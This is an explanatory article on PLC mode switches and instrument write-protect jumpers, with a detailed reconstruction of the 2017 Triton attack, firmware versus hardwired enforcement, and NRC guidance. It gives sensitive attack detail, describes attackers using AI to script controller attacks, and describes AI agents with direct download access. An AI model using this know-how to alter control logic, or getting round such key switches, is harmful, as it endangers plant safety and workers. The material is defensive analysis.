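# Controller mode switches and hardware write protection as a barrier to changes made through AI

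## What do a controller's mode switch and a write-protect jumper do?

Many controllers, the small computers that run factories, waterworks and refineries, have a physical switch on the front, often with a key, that sets whether anyone can change their program. Many of the measuring instruments that feed them have a cruder device, a jumper or slide switch under the cover that blocks changes to the instrument's settings. Plant owners rely on both as a last barrier that should still block a message after it has got past every firewall and password. AI systems now write control programs, and some can also load them, so what these switches and jumpers block, and how, matters more than it used to.

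### A tank, a pump and two controllers

Suppose, for example, that a pump fills a tank five metres high and the process downstream draws liquid from it. A transmitter at the foot of the tank measures the pressure of the liquid above it, which gives the level, and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller, or PLC ("controller" from here on). The controller starts the pump when the level falls to two metres and stops it when the level reaches four.

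A PLC has a user-programmable memory that holds instructions for logic, timing, counting, feedback control and the like, according to NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), the US standards institute's handbook on securing industrial systems. It runs those instructions in an endless loop. On each pass, or scan, the controller reads its sensors and stored values, works through the logic and sends new commands to the pumps and valves. The process responds, and the response becomes the input to the next scan. (This is the account in *PLCBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that have access to controllers.)

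The controller's memory holds a program and data. The program here is a rule that stops the pump when the level reaches the stop value, and the data includes the stop value itself, four metres. An engineer who wants a different rule has to send a new program (a program download), but an operator who wants the pump to stop at 3.8 metres only has to change a number (a data write). The firmware, the maker's built-in software, runs the control program and handles network messages. Makers update firmware too, so somebody could also change it from a distance.

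If the controller fails, or its program is wrong, the tank overflows. Where an overflow could hurt someone, the plant has a second, separate computer called a safety controller, with its own level transmitter and its own means of cutting power to the pump. Its only job is to bring the plant to a safe state when the process passes a limit. Here it cuts power to the pump at 4.5 metres whatever the ordinary controller is doing, which engineers call a high-level trip. NIST notes that safety systems historically had no connection to the rest of the control system, but that some modern ones communicate with it or even share a device with it. Messages can reach a safety controller that is on a network, as the 2017 Triton attack in Saudi Arabia showed.

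### How a program gets into the controller

Engineers write programs on an engineering workstation, a computer that runs the controller maker's programming software. If the plant adds a second pump and the rule has to change, the engineer opens the project file, which contains the control logic and configuration settings. The engineer edits the logic and compiles it into a form the controller can run. The workstation then connects to the controller over the plant network and sends a request to load the new program.

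A full download overwrites the controller's entire program and configuration. This typically requires stopping the controller, according to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and nothing controls the tank for those seconds or minutes. Engineers therefore often prefer an online edit or a program append, which change part of the program while the controller keeps running. The catalogue's general entry, *Program Download* (2020), notes that attackers may also prefer these methods to avoid disrupting the physical process.

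The mode switch comes between the request and the transfer. If the switch is at RUN, the controller should refuse the request. The workstation then shows an error, and the old program keeps filling the tank to four metres. Somebody has to walk to the cabinet and turn the key before the download can go ahead.

### RUN, REMOTE and PROGRAM

A controller's mode switch usually has RUN, REMOTE and PROGRAM positions. Broadly, RUN executes the program and blocks changes to it, PROGRAM allows changes and usually halts the process logic, and REMOTE lets software choose the mode. The details vary by maker and product line, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Change Operating Mode* (2020). Rockwell Automation's *Controller Operation Modes* describes one maker's version, in which REMOTE covers several modes. The table shows the two that matter most.

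| Switch position and mode | Control program runs | Online edit | Full download | Software can change the mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RUN | yes | no | no | no |
| REMOTE, running | yes | yes | no | yes |
| REMOTE, programming | no | yes | yes | yes |
| PROGRAM | no | yes | yes | no |

The last column matters most. A controller in REMOTE refuses a full download while it is running the plant, but the programming software can switch it to programming mode first, so the sender needs only one extra command. In RUN, the controller refuses both the mode change and the download. The difference between RUN and REMOTE is easy to miss from the control room because the tank fills and empties the same way in both.

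In PROGRAM, the controller accepts a download, but software cannot then start it, so a person has to come back and turn the key before the new program runs. Rockwell warns against using PROGRAM as an emergency stop. The outputs go to the state configured for that mode, and if the pump's configured state is "on", the tank keeps filling with no logic to stop it.

NIST recommends keeping the keys of controllers and safety systems at "Run" except during active programming. Rockwell Automation's *Change the Operation Mode* adds that the owner should take the key out, and lists firmware updates, downloads and online edits among the things RUN prohibits. A joint advisory by seven US agencies, the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), gives similar advice but also recommends checking the project before turning the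 key to RUN, because the switch locks in whatever program is there, even a bad one.

### The jumper on the instrument

A controller with a perfect program still depends on what its instruments report. The transmitter on the tank sends the level as an electric current between 4 and 20 milliamps (mA), and somebody has to set what those two ends mean. If 4 mA stands for empty and 20 mA for five metres, the current at any level is

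current = 4 + 16 × (level ÷ 5)

so the safety controller's trip point of 4.5 metres corresponds to 18.4 mA. Now suppose that someone, by mistake or on purpose, resets the top of that transmitter's range to ten metres. A brim-full tank then produces only 12 mA. The safety controller, which still assumes a five-metre range, takes this to be 2.5 metres and never trips. Nobody has touched its program, and its key may have been at RUN the whole time.

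The write-protect jumper exists to prevent this sort of change. A common example is the security switch in a widely sold pressure transmitter, which Emerson's *Rosemount 3051 Pressure Transmitter with 4-20 mA HART Protocol* (2024) describes. With the switch at its locked position, the transmitter rejects every configuration request, whether it arrives by Bluetooth, from the buttons and display on the instrument, or over HART, a protocol that carries digital messages to and from instruments. An earlier manual for the same model, Rosemount (2012), has a jumper in place of the switch, with the same function. ("Jumper" here covers both kinds.)

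Moving the switch is inconvenient because the technician has to secure the control loop, remove power, take off the housing cover and slide the switch with a small screwdriver. In an explosive atmosphere, opening the cover on a live instrument is itself a hazard. Even a well-run plant removes this protection from time to time, because Emerson tells owners to lock the switch in safety systems during normal operation, unlock it for proof tests (the periodic checks that a safety function still works) and lock it again afterwards.

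### What the barrier consists of

The barrier has three parts that can fail separately: a means of sensing the switch's position, a means of enforcing it, and a definite set of operations that the device refuses.

Sensing is the simplest. Turning the key moves a contact, and the electronics register its position. On many controllers, the control program can then read that position as a diagnostic value, according to *Operating Mode Monitoring*, an entry in MITRE's D3FEND catalogue of defensive techniques. The entry recommends using the value to sound an alarm when someone puts the controller into a programming mode. This is good practice, and it also shows that the key's position on such controllers becomes data inside a computer.

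A switch's position blocks changes only if something enforces it, and there are two basic ways to do that. In a firmware-enforced switch, the firmware reads the position and rejects certain requests. In a hardwired switch, the contact itself breaks or gates the signal path, so software cannot override it. The two can look identical from the outside, but an attacker could defeat the first by exploiting a firmware bug or replacing the firmware, while defeating the second requires someone to close the circuit by hand.

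People are most likely to assume, rather than check, which operations the controller refuses, because "locked" suggests that it refuses all of them. On Rockwell's controllers, RUN blocks downloads, online edits, firmware updates and mode changes, but the controller still exchanges data with other controllers, which the plant needs in order to work. If a maker's list of refused operations does not include data writes, a message can still change the pump's stop value from four metres to six, even when the sensing and enforcement are both flawless.

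### Why a key at all?

Passwords, user accounts and software locks can refuse the same operations, but a remote party cannot operate a physical switch. Diaz, writing as a product marketing manager for Emerson's safety controllers, makes this case for the switch in *Security for Safety System Logic Solvers*. Stealing every password in the company would not let a remote intruder turn it. The same transmitter manual describes a software lock as well as the physical switch, and both reject changes from every source. A technician turns the software lock on and off with a communication device, so the command that opens it arrives by the same kind of channel as the changes it is meant to block.

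Physical presence is a narrow test, though. Diaz concedes that a key leaves no record in the system of who turned it, does not check that person's privileges, and cannot lock itself if someone walks away. The switch also cannot limit access to one particular change. An engineer who turns the key to REMOTE to load a revised pump program opens the controller to anyone else on the network whom its other protections do not stop. Nor does the switch examine the program that arrives, so it would let through careful work, a typing error or sabotage alike.

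A language model cannot turn the key, however capable it becomes. But once a person has turned the key to allow changes, the switch does not protect against whatever the model wrote.

### Three routes for a change made through AI

An AI-mediated change is one that an AI system wrote, proposed or sent, whether for the plant's operator or for an attacker. The program that reaches the controller may be identical in every case. The cases differ in who sends it and whether anyone at the plant meant to allow it.

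In the most ordinary case, an AI assistant drafts the change and a person loads it. *Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun, Ashiwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns a written description of how a plant should behave into control logic on a controller. Language models do the early steps, including the drafting, under a control engineer's supervision. Commercial products go somewhat further. Siemens sells an Eigen Engineering Agent that plans, writes and validates control software alongside its own programming tool, and reports that more than 100 companies in 19 countries use it. In this case, an authorised engineer turns the controller's key to let the change in, because the change is intended.

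On another route, an AI agent with write access sends the change itself. The software connections this needs exist. CODESYS's *AI Meets IEC 61131-3* describes a connector that gives language models direct access to controller projects in the company's development software. The directory listing for TiaCommander, a similar tool for Siemens controllers, includes downloading to the controller among its functions. This route differs little from the assistant's. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) demonstrates an assistant on a small machine that sorts metal discs by colour. The assistant has four levels of access, which let it advise, write code, compile it and deploy it to the controller, but the engineer has to confirm the deployment explicitly in a web application. Without that step, the assistant would be an agent that loads its own code over the same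 connection. A key at RUN would still block the change, so anyone who wants such an agent to work unattended has a reason to leave the key at REMOTE.

In the remaining route, an attacker uses AI to make the change. In August 2026, five US agencies warned in the NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that intruders were using AI to generate attack scripts for a common family of controllers and disguising the scripts as legitimate monitoring tools. The agencies wrote that AI had sharply cut the expertise and time such scripts require, and they judged the activity to be reconnaissance and preparation for later disruption. The tools can read and write the controllers' memory and programs, and the intruders had already written to data blocks, where the controllers keep their working values. Writing to a data block needs no program download, so a switch that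 refused only downloads would not have stopped it.

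## What happened in the 2017 Triton attack, and would the switch have stopped it?

The 2017 Triton attack, in which AI played no known part, is the best-documented test of a controller's key. Intruders put their own code on at least six safety controllers at a Saudi refinery, and the key was at PROGRAM on all six. According to a later US indictment, other safety controllers at the plant accepted new code only after someone turned a key, and the intruders targeted the ones without that requirement. The attack is therefore unusually good evidence of what a key at RUN would have prevented, and of what it could no longer prevent once the intruders' code was on the controllers.

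### The plant and its safety controllers

The refinery was Petro Rabigh, a 3,000-acre complex on the Red Sea coast that makes fuel and more than five million tons of petrochemicals a year. Its safety controllers were Tricons, part of Schneider Electric's Triconex line. They protected equipment including the burners and sulfur recovery units, where a malfunction could have caused an explosion or released toxic gas. The fullest public account of the attack comes from E&E News, an energy news service that drew on interviews and unpublished documents.

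A Tricon has three main processors that all run the same program. If a Tricon guarded the tank in the earlier example, each processor would separately check whether the level had passed 4.5 metres, and the controller would follow the majority. According to *TRISIS Malware* (2017), an early analysis by the industrial security company Dragos, the controller takes a processor out of service if its outputs differ from those of the other two. This arrangement is meant to catch failing hardware, but it also exposed the attack.

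The Tricon's key differs from the Rockwell key. It has a fourth position, STOP, which halts the program, and its REMOTE position lets other systems write to the program's variables, according to Midnight Blue, a security firm that analysed the malware in January 2018. On a Rockwell controller, REMOTE allows program downloads. A Tricon blocks them in both REMOTE and RUN, according to ICS-CERT's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017), the first report on the malware from the US government's team for industrial control incidents.

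A Tricon also differs from a Rockwell controller in that it can keep running its program and protecting the plant with the key at PROGRAM, so a key in the wrong position has no visible effect on the process.

### From the office network to the safety workstation

The intruders were in the company's office network by May 2017. E&E News attributes this to a badly configured firewall. Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), which reconstructs the attack from public reports, says they also got in through the refinery's remote-access connection. The indictment does not explain how the intruders first got in, according to Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*.

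The intruders moved from the office network to the plant's historian, a server that records process data. Around 29 May they used the historian and stolen administrator passwords to reach an engineering workstation connected to the safety controllers. They installed a back door so they could return. They also collected the controllers' log files and studied how the workstation communicated with the controllers.

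From there the intruders could do whatever an engineer could do at the workstation, but they could not turn the physical keys on the safety controllers. According to Dark Reading's account of the indictment, they found that some of the controllers would accept new code only after someone turned the key to PROGRAM, and that others were already in that mode. The number of each is unclear.

### Two shutdowns

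On 2 June the intruders loaded an early version of their malware onto a safety controller whose mode switch was set to PROGRAM. Within minutes the controller detected a fault and shut the refinery down. Schneider's specialists ran tests on site and took the controller to their laboratory, where they found nothing very unusual, according to E&E News. Idaho National Laboratory says the specialists blamed a mechanical failure. The plant restarted after about a week.

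Julian Gutmanis, a security specialist who worked on the later investigation, said the June inquiry was "insufficient" in scope and missed an opportunity to find the attackers (CyberScoop, *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented*, 2019). The intruders had two more months in the network, which they used to test new versions.

The second shutdown came at 7:43 p.m. on Friday 4 August. By then the malware was on six safety controllers. According to the podcast Darknet Diaries, nobody had approved any change to the controllers for that evening, and the keys were a ten-minute walk from the control room.

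The intruders probably did not intend either shutdown. A Tricon's processors compare their programs as well as their results, and in August that comparison failed, so the controllers put the plant into a safe state. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes this to bugs in the malware. US government tests found one possible bug. The malware would try up to three times to write its program to the controller, but any attempt after the first made at least one of the main processors fault.

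Accounts differ on what the control room saw that evening. E&E News writes that the engineers on shift noticed nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor. According to Idaho National Laboratory, operators saw alarms reporting that safety controllers were in program mode, and dismissed them because procedures required them to acknowledge such alarms only once a day. Both accounts could be right if the alarm came up every day, since the engineers would then not have considered it unusual.

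The accounts also disagree on several details:

- Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* dates the second incident to 7 August. The more detailed accounts give 4 August.
- Idaho National Laboratory has all six infected controllers starting the shutdown, while E&E News has two emergency shutdown systems doing so.
- Dark Reading writes that the malware copied itself from one safety controller to others. Dragos found that each run of the malware could affect only one target, which the person running it had to specify, so it is more likely that the intruders ran it once for each controller.
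- The second outage lasted ten days according to Idaho National Laboratory, and "several days" according to a joint US advisory, CISA's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors*.

Idaho National Laboratory also puts the lost revenue at about $938,000, which is hard to believe for a complete ten-day shutdown. E&E News puts the company's annual sales at more than $9 billion, or about $25 million a day, so $938,000 is less than an hour's sales. The figure may cover something narrower, or much of the complex may have kept running, since E&E News says that only part of it went offline.

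### Discovery and indictment

After the August shutdown, the plant's engineers investigated further than they had in June and found unexplained traffic between the office network and the plant's workstations. Petro Rabigh called in a team from Saudi Aramco, an oil company that owned 37.5 percent of the business. The team found the malware's files on the plant's computers, along with a lot of other malware.

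The intruders deleted traces of their tools from the engineering workstations after realising that the team had spotted them. When the plant changed its passwords and began sending login codes by text message, the intruders altered the phone numbers in the company's contact lists so that the codes came to them. Petro Rabigh then hired the security company FireEye. In December 2017 FireEye, Dragos and the US government each published a report on the malware, which they called Triton, Trisis and HatMan respectively.

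In October 2018 FireEye linked the attack to a government research institute in Moscow with "high confidence", though it said it had no specific evidence that the institute had built the malware. A US grand jury indicted Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at the institute, in June 2021, and the government made the indictment public in March 2022. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* lists the charges as conspiracy to damage an energy facility, attempting to damage an energy facility, and conspiracy to commit computer fraud. The indictment also alleges that Gladkikh and his co-conspirators researched similar refineries in the United States in 2018 and tried and failed to hack the company that owned them.

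No court has tested these allegations. The indictment did not name the refinery, but the British government said it was in Saudi Arabia, and Hart Energy noted that earlier reports had identified it as Petro Rabigh. The most important claim here is that the intruders attacked controllers already in program mode, and other sources support it. E&E News reported three years before the indictment that the intruders could overwrite only the devices "left in 'program' mode", and Dragos reported the key's position in December 2017.

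### How the malware worked

The US cybersecurity agency CISA published the most detailed official analysis, *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), which expands the government's 2017 report. It describes an attack in stages, and the key's position affects only the early ones.

On the workstation, the intruders first ran a program that looked like Schneider's tool for reviewing logs. It communicated with the safety controller using the same protocol as Schneider's programming software. Schneider had never published that protocol, so the intruders had probably worked it out by studying network traffic and similar protocols. The protocol required no password or other proof of identity, so the controller could not distinguish the malware's requests from an engineer's.

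Before loading anything, the malware requested the controller's status and checked that the key was at PROGRAM and that the existing safety program was valid and running. If the key was in any other position, the attempt ended.

If the checks passed, the malware used a partial download to add a program to the ones already on the controller, without having to stop the safety program. It first sent a tiny program that only set one value. After reading that value back to confirm that the program had run, the malware sent the real one.

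The added program ran once every scan, about once a second, like any other program on the controller. Control programs normally have limited privileges and cannot alter the firmware. This one exploited a firmware flaw to gain full privileges. ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018) describes the problem as two related vulnerabilities. Some firmware functions used data from the control program's memory without checking it, and the firmware saved sensitive processor settings in a predictable place. ICS-CERT rated the more serious vulnerability 9.0 out of 10.

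With full privileges, the program copied an implant, a small piece of hidden code that waits for instructions, into the working copy of the firmware in the controller's memory. It also disabled the self-check that would have detected the altered firmware. The malware on the workstation then overwrote the added program with one that did nothing, probably because deleting it would have required a full download and stopping the controller.

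From then on, anyone on the safety network who knew how to address the implant could read the controller's memory, change it or run new code. CISA fixed some bugs in a copy of the implant and confirmed in tests that it could run arbitrary code.

All of this applies to one main processor, the MP3008, with firmware versions 10.0 to 10.4. The refinery had version 10.3. CISA found in tests that the unmodified malware did not work on earlier or later firmware, but the agency did not know whether modified malware would.

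No one found code that would have caused physical damage. Midnight Blue concluded that investigators had caught the intruders still preparing the implants, so their next steps can only be inferred. The intruders had access to the ordinary control system as well as the safety controllers, which suggests that they wanted to be able to create a dangerous condition and stop the safety system from responding to it. If they had only wanted to shut the plant down, they would not have needed an implant.

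The firmware flaw was not publicly known at first. Dragos wrote in December 2017 that the malware used no real vulnerability, and Midnight Blue said much the same a month later. If they had been right, the malware would only have taken advantage of a key switch left in a position that allowed changes, and turning the switch to block changes would have ended the intruders' control. The later government analysis overturned this conclusion by showing that the malware did exploit a firmware flaw.

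### Would RUN have stopped the first load?

The switch would have stopped the malware as it was built. If every Tricon at Petro Rabigh had been set to RUN on 2 June, the intruders' program on the workstation would have checked the controller's status, detected that the key was in the wrong position for the attack, and exited without changing the controller's memory.

That check was in the malware, though, and its developers could have removed it. The switch is a dependable barrier only if the controller itself would have refused the load. ICS-CERT says that a Tricon at RUN or REMOTE cannot be programmed, and its later advisory says that the malware needs the key at PROGRAM to deploy. Dragos' *TRISIS Takeaways*, a summary of a later conference talk, also calls RUN and REMOTE "effective at preventing an initial infection".

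The intruders' behaviour also suggests that they knew of no way to load code onto a controller with its key at RUN. They had studied these controllers closely enough to reproduce an unpublished protocol and exploit a previously unknown flaw, yet they wrote a check for the key's position and went after controllers where it was already at PROGRAM. They would have had little reason to check the key or choose those controllers if they had known how to load code regardless.

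The evidence has limits. CISA describes tests on different firmware versions, but no test in which someone tried to load the malware with the key at RUN. Midnight Blue notes that a function block in a plant's own control program can override the read-only state of RUN, so the changes that RUN blocks depend partly on how the engineers wrote that program. The conclusion also covers only the methods this malware used. Later flaws in the Tricon's communication module, which is separate from the main processor, raise separate questions about the key.

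Keeping all the keys at RUN also would not have removed the intruders. They would still have had the workstation, the stolen passwords and access to the ordinary control system. They might even have stayed hidden for longer. Faults caused by their malware shut the plant down in June and August and led to the investigation, and with all the keys at RUN those shutdowns probably would not have happened.

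With the key at RUN, the intruders could still have waited for an engineer to turn it for legitimate work. ICS-CERT points out that a key can rarely stay at RUN forever, because plants change and some safety systems need reprogramming fairly often. The intruders had been in the network for about three months by the August shutdown, and one reprogramming session might have been enough. Keeping the key at RUN would have limited them to perhaps a few hours of planned work, instead of letting them act at any time, and engineers are present during that work and more likely to notice anything odd.

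All of this would hold equally if an AI system had written the malware.

### What the key could do once the implant was in place

The key gave much less protection after the first successful load, because the implant responded to the attackers with the key in any position, including RUN. The table shows how the outcome depends on the order of events.

| State of the safety controller | Key at RUN | Key at PROGRAM |
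| --- | --- | --- |
| No malware yet | refuses the first load | accepts the first load |
| Implant in memory | implant still works | implant still works |
| After a full reset | implant gone, new load refused | implant gone, new load possible |

If a supervisor at Petro Rabigh had noticed the program-mode alarms an hour after the infection and turned all six keys to RUN, the alarms would have cleared and the controllers would have looked secure, but the intruders could still have changed the safety logic. On the tank in the earlier example, they could have raised the trip point from 4.5 metres to 6 metres, which is above the top of the tank.

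An engineer inspecting the controller might not have found the change either. According to Dragos, malware in this position can intercept anything the controller reports, and there is no certain way to tell from outside whether the hardware is infected.

Chemical Facility Security News (2018), a blog on security in the chemical industry, concluded from the government's analysis that the malware "bypasses" the manual switch. The analysis was describing the implant, which does bypass the switch, but the malware could not have installed the implant without the key at PROGRAM.

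The implant could work in RUN because it was inside the firmware, below the level at which the controller accepts or refuses a program download. Its operators sent a type of message that the controller normally answers in any key position, and the altered firmware treated it as an instruction, so they did not need to send another download. Any switch enforced by firmware is vulnerable to altered firmware in this way.

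A full reset clears the implant, because it was only in working memory and the permanent copy of the firmware was intact. Midnight Blue was unsure about this in January 2018, but CISA and Dragos both confirm it.

Resetting a safety controller, however, would normally stop the part of the plant it protects, because safety systems commonly put their outputs into a safe state when the controller loses power. A reset also erases evidence that investigators need. If the key is still at PROGRAM when the controller restarts, an intruder who still controls the workstation can load the malware again. The owner therefore has to reset the controller, turn the key away from PROGRAM, and get the intruders off the network.

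### Dragos and the US government on the controller's defences

Two of the main analyses seem to disagree about how well the Tricon's own security features protect it. In December 2017 Dragos wrote that arbitrary logic changes are not possible with the switch at RUN, and that this "substantially" reduces the likelihood of manipulation. In 2019 CISA wrote that the onboard security features of Triconex hardware "do not serve as effective prevention/mitigation".

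But CISA's examples are different features. One is a list of network addresses from which the controller accepts commands. The other, on newer models, is a digital certificate that proves a program came from an authorised workstation. CISA's objection to both is that the intruders already controlled the workstation. Their commands would have come from an approved address, and they could have used the certificate stored on the machine.

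The objection does not apply to the key, which is not on the workstation. Like CISA, Dragos has little confidence in the other features. Its analysts found that an attacker can easily fake an approved network address and that the controller does not enforce passwords.

The sources conflict on a small point. The first Dragos report treated RUN as ruling out all unauthorised changes, which is wrong for a controller that already has the implant. Dragos did not yet know about the firmware flaw, and it later corrected the point. ICS-CERT's more careful report, published five days after Dragos's, recommended moving the key to PROGRAM only when necessary. It added that no measure on its list, including this one, would stop the malware in all circumstances.

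CISA's final advice emphasised using several layers of defence and keeping attackers from reaching the safety controllers at all. That is sound advice, but at Petro Rabigh the outer layers had already failed by the end of May. After that, the physical key was the only protection these sources discuss that the intruders could not operate remotely.

### What Schneider Electric changed and advised

Schneider fixed the flaw in newer firmware. AusCERT's *ESB 2018.1187* (2018) reproduces an April 2018 advisory that told customers to move to the latest 11.x version. The FBI dates the fix to version 11.3, released in June 2018. By that December, Schneider was recommending version 11.4 on a newer model, the Tricon CX, with further protections against the malware's techniques.

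Newer models also drop the built-in back-door accounts that Dragos had criticised, and the controller and the workstation must now prove their identities to each other. These changes make it harder to send commands from another computer on the network, but they give much less protection against intruders who have taken over the authorised workstation, as happened at Petro Rabigh.

Schneider offered to check controllers already in service for the malware and remove it. Customers could collect the data themselves but had to send it to Schneider for analysis, and from February 2019 they needed a support contract. The FBI warned in March 2022 that older versions were still in use and vulnerable to a similar attack. The key matters most at sites that have not upgraded, because any program that gets into the controller can still exploit the firmware flaw.

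The rest of Schneider's advice was that owners should isolate the safety network, connect programming workstations only to that network, lock the controllers in cabinets, never leave them in PROGRAM mode, and remove the key and store it securely. The FBI later added that owners of any make of safety controller should manage changes of key position as formally as other changes to the system, and audit the physical keys regularly.

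Schneider also told owners to set up an alarm that shows on operators' screens whenever a key is at PROGRAM. According to Idaho National Laboratory, Petro Rabigh's operators had such an alarm in August 2017 and acknowledged it once a day. The alarm helps only where keys are normally at RUN, so that it goes off rarely enough for someone to check the key.

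## Is the switch enforced by a circuit or by software?

The Triton implant kept working with the key at RUN because the intruders had altered the firmware that enforces the key position. A hardwired switch does not have this weakness. The US nuclear regulator recommends hardwired switches in its guidance for reactor safety systems, but it approved the Tricon, whose key only sets two bits for software to read. Security researchers have since found flaws in the Tricon, and in software that hundreds of other manufacturers build into their controllers, that show how a key switch can fail to block changes when it relies on code.

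### Two ways to refuse a download

Suppose someone sends a new program to the controller that runs the tank's pump, and the key is at RUN. If firmware enforces the switch, the refusal takes several steps. The network port receives the message, and the firmware copies it into memory and works out what kind of message it is. If it is a download request, the firmware looks up the key's position and either accepts the request or returns an error. In its simplest form, the rule is

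if the key is at PROGRAM, accept the download; otherwise refuse it

The firmware handles data from an unknown sender before it reaches the check. If it mishandles that data, the sender may be able to run code on the controller without the check running.

With a hardwired switch, the message does not reach the firmware at all.

The two kinds of switch give the same result for an ordinary download request, whether it comes from an engineer, a script or an AI agent. They differ when the sender has found a flaw in the firmware.

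### The AND gate

An AND gate is a small electronic circuit with two inputs and one output. The output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. A designer can use the gate as a lock by connecting one input to the key and the other to the line that carries the data.

| Input from the switch | Input from the data line | Output to the controller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
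| 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first two rows the switch supplies a 0, and the output is 0 whatever is on the data line. In the last two rows the switch supplies a 1, and the output is a copy of the data. If a message starts with the bits 1 0 1 1, the controller receives 0 0 0 0 with the switch in the blocking position and 1 0 1 1 with it in the other. In arithmetic terms,

output = switch × data

The switch's value arrives on its own wire, so nothing in the message can change it. When the switch is set to block changes, every message comes out as a row of zeros, however cleverly it is written.

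However, an AND gate cannot filter messages by type. Firmware can refuse a download and still let an operator lower the pump's stop value from four metres to 3.8, but an AND gate on the same line would block both. A plant with a hardwired switch therefore needs a separate line for programming, or must do without some everyday traffic while the switch is blocking. That is one plausible reason for a maker to enforce the key in firmware.

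### What the nuclear regulator asks for

Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, define a hardwired switch in item 10 of *Highly-Integrated Control Rooms—Communications Issues (HICRc)* (2007), also known as Interim Staff Guidance 04. A reactor has several separate, redundant sets of safety equipment, which the NRC calls divisions. The guidance covers messages between divisions, and between a division and equipment outside the safety system, such as a maintenance workstation.

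Under item 10, plants should protect a division's software from alteration while the division is in operation. Hardwired interlocks or the physical disconnection of maintenance equipment should prevent online changes. The NRC accepts three kinds of restriction on a workstation:

- someone disconnects the cable
- a keylock switch physically opens the circuit that carries the data
- a keylock switch interrupts the connection through hardwired logic, such as an AND gate that uses no software or firmware

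The NRC does not accept a disconnection that relies on software. Software may still record the switch's position or keep the workstation from treating the broken connection as a fault.

Read strictly, the three-part list applies to a narrower rule in the same item, that a workstation should be physically unable to change more than one division at a time. But NRC staff have also applied the list to the key that protects a controller's program, as they did for the Tricon.

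The NRC was mostly concerned with accidents. Elsewhere in the guidance, it asks for protection that works despite any malfunction, design error or software error outside the division, and its list of credible faults includes messages too long for the receiving memory. Attackers cause that sort of fault on purpose. A circuit that blocks a corrupted message from a broken workstation also blocks a malicious one, so the rule works as a security measure too.

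The guidance is not a regulation, and a plant's owner can propose another way of meeting the same requirement.

### Setpoints have their own rule

Item 10 is less strict about settings than about software. A workstation may change setpoints and other parameters if the affected channel is out of service. It may also change them on a working channel if the change goes through a pair of processors that share a block of memory.

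In that arrangement, one processor handles communications and the other runs the safety function. The communications processor writes incoming values to fixed locations in the shared memory, and the safety processor reads them there. The safety processor does not exchange acknowledgements with outside equipment, and messages from outside its division cannot interrupt it or redirect it to different instructions. If it cannot access the shared memory in time, it must complete its safety function without the new data.

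This protects the program and the timing of the safety function, but not the values the program uses, such as trip points. On the tank, a workstation could use this route to raise the high-level trip to 6 metres without changing any instruction. Restricting the workstation to one division at a time limits the damage. In a plant with four divisions, if one has a bad trip point, the other three still have good ones, and somebody has to move a cable or turn a key before the workstation can reach another division.

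The allowance exists because plants have to recalibrate their trip points and cannot reprogram the safety system each time. But it means that even under this strict rule, a circuit does not block every harmful change.

### The guidance since 2007

The NRC revised the guidance once, in March 2009, and item 10 is the same in the NRC's *Highly-Integrated Control Rooms—Communications Issues (HICRc)* (2009). The NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Associated with Digital Instrumentation & Controls*, a status page, lists the guidance as closed and incorporated into Revision 4 of Regulatory Guide 1.152 in July 2023. The NRC issued the final guide in the notice *Criteria for Programmable Digital Devices in Safety-Related Systems of Nuclear Power Plants* (2023).

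In the draft of that revision, the NRC said it was including the "applicable" guidance on independence from the older document. Some items may therefore have been changed or left out, so anyone designing a reactor system now should check item 10 against the current guide. The 2007 text is still a useful definition of a hardwired switch for any industry.

### Two bits for a key

The Tricon's metal key operates three switches at once, one for each main processor, and each processor reads its switch as a two-bit value. This description comes from *DI&C-ISG-04 Conformance Report* (McDonald, 2011), which Invensys, the Tricon's maker at the time, prepared for the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California.

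| Key position | Value |
| --- | --- |
| STOP | 00 |
| PROGRAM | 01 |
| RUN | 10 |
| REMOTE | 11 |

The three processors vote on the value and act on the majority. If one contact breaks, or a bit flips in one processor, the other two outvote it. RUN and PROGRAM also differ in both bits, so a single flipped bit cannot turn one into the other even on one processor.

This protects well against worn contacts and random faults, but not against malicious code that runs on all three processors, because the vote only establishes the key's position and software still has to act on the result.

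### How the NRC judged the Tricon

McDonald called the key a "physical interlock" and reported no deviation from item 10. Five months later, in February 2012, Invensys described the key more exactly in a comment on the NRC's draft general evaluation of the Tricon. It proposed stating that the key "sets 2 bits within the software" and does not physically disconnect anything or interrupt the connection through hardwired logic. NRC staff accepted that wording, according to the NRC's *Resolution of Comments by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation*.

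The same company gave both descriptions of the same key. The key is physical and prevents changes, so "physical interlock" is not exactly false, but a buyer who read only that phrase could easily assume that the key breaks a circuit.

Invensys also asked the NRC to soften a passage about the programming computer. The draft would have required plants to keep the computer disconnected from a Tricon on safety duty. In the final wording, each plant controls the connection through its own procedures, which the NRC reviews when the plant applies to install the system. Keeping the cable unplugged would have met item 10 without the key, but whether it stays unplugged now depends on the plant.

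The NRC approved version 10 of the Tricon for safety-related use in an evaluation dated 12 April 2012, as Control Global's *U.S. NRC Certifies Invensys' Triconex Controller Version 10* (2012) reported. It then had to decide whether the controller was acceptable at a particular plant. In the NRC's *Diablo Canyon Power Plant, Units 1 and 2* (2016), staff wrote that the Tricon "does not fully meet" item 10, because the key relies on software. In the same part of the evaluation they concluded that the design complied, since the owner had justified an alternative that combined procedures with other features of the system:

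- The plant's procedures restrict access to the key.
- An alarm sounds in the control room whenever the key leaves RUN.
- Each maintenance workstation communicates only with the Tricon in its own division.
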